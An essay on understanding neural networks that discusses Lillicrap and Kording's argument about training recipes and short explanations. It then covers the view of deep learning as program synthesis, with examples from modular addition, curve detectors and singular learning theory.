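Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest looking for understanding in the training procedure instead of the weights. In fewer than 100 lines of code, a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can learn what each line does and use the same ideas to build other networks. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how they distinguish a cat from a dog.

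"What does it mean to understand a neural network?" (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that a meaningful explanation has to be short, and that some skills may not have one. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have tried for centuries to write down rules for good play in Go, with limited success. Object recognition may also lack a short explanation. Knowing what a balloon is includes knowing that it is made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold one. Such facts come from the world rather than from any general principle, so a network that has learned thousands of them can't be small. At the time of the paper, researchers could not easily compress a network for recognising 1,000 kinds of object below about 100,000 parameters.

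The argument is convincing for someone who wants to build a network, because the code shows what to change. A file of weights is of little use beyond the task the network already does.

The training recipe is much less helpful to someone who has to decide whether to trust a particular network. The code, the data and the seed determine every weight, but the only known way to find out what they produce is to run the training. The short program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem has the same problem. The same 100 lines of code that produce a good classifier from good data also produce a dangerous one from data that somebody has tampered with. The data are also large, and Lillicrap and Kording concede that a person could look through all the images and labels without understanding them as a whole.

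They also leave open the possibility that people will one day understand trained networks. As a demanding test of success, they propose having a language in which we could write a powerful network without training it. There has been some progress by this standard since 2019. Olah's handwritten curve detectors pass the test for a small part of a vision network, and ARC's handwritten network for finding the second-largest number is more accurate than the trained one it imitates. Nobody has written a whole image classifier by hand in this way.

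### Deep learning as program synthesis

Some researchers think training works because it searches for short programs that explain the data. If so, much of what a network learns would have a compact description, even if the individual facts do not.

The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who described an ideal method of prediction in the 1960s. It gives every program that reproduces the observations so far a weight that halves with each additional bit of length, so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. No algorithm can carry out this method exactly, because it would have to determine which programs ever produce the observed output, and some run forever without producing it. Training a feedforward network avoids this problem because every setting of the weights gives a program that stops.

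Modular addition is the best example. Storing the answers to the roughly 3,830 training sums in a table takes about 26,000 bits, while the rule "add the numbers, and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more" takes a few hundred. Gradient descent first found something like the table and later something like a rule. Vision networks also reuse parts, as programs do. For example, their curve detectors help detect circles, spirals and other shapes.

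But the transformer has the same number of weights whether it has memorised the sums or learned to add, so "short" can't refer to the size of the file. One proposal is to measure length by how precisely the weights must be set. Suppose one solution has a loss of w² near its minimum and another has a loss of w⁴. To keep the loss below 0.0001, w must lie within 0.01 of the minimum in the first case and within 0.1 in the second. The second range is ten times as wide, so specifying a value that works takes about 3.3 fewer bits.

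Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory makes this precise. It proves that a learner who considers all possible weights, and gives more credit to those that fit the data better, tends to favour solutions with wide ranges. Gradient descent instead follows a single path, and it is still unclear how far the theory applies to it.

The arithmetic models of Lee and colleagues provide evidence on both sides. The larger one solved all 200 problems that combined addition and multiplication in an order missing from its training data, so it can't simply have memorised the sequences. But it stayed accurate only for numbers within its training range, whereas a short program for addition would also work for larger numbers.

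The examples that support the view are also a biased sample. Researchers publish the networks in which they found an algorithm, and often choose tasks that a simple algorithm can solve. Most units in ARC's 432-parameter network still have no clear description and may not be part of any short program.

This reasoning can also be circular. If we call a solution simple because training found it, then saying that training tends to find simple solutions explains nothing. The theory needs a measure of simplicity that we can calculate without training the network first. We could then test the theory by, for example, predicting which of Zhong and colleagues' networks will learn the Clock and which the Pizza.
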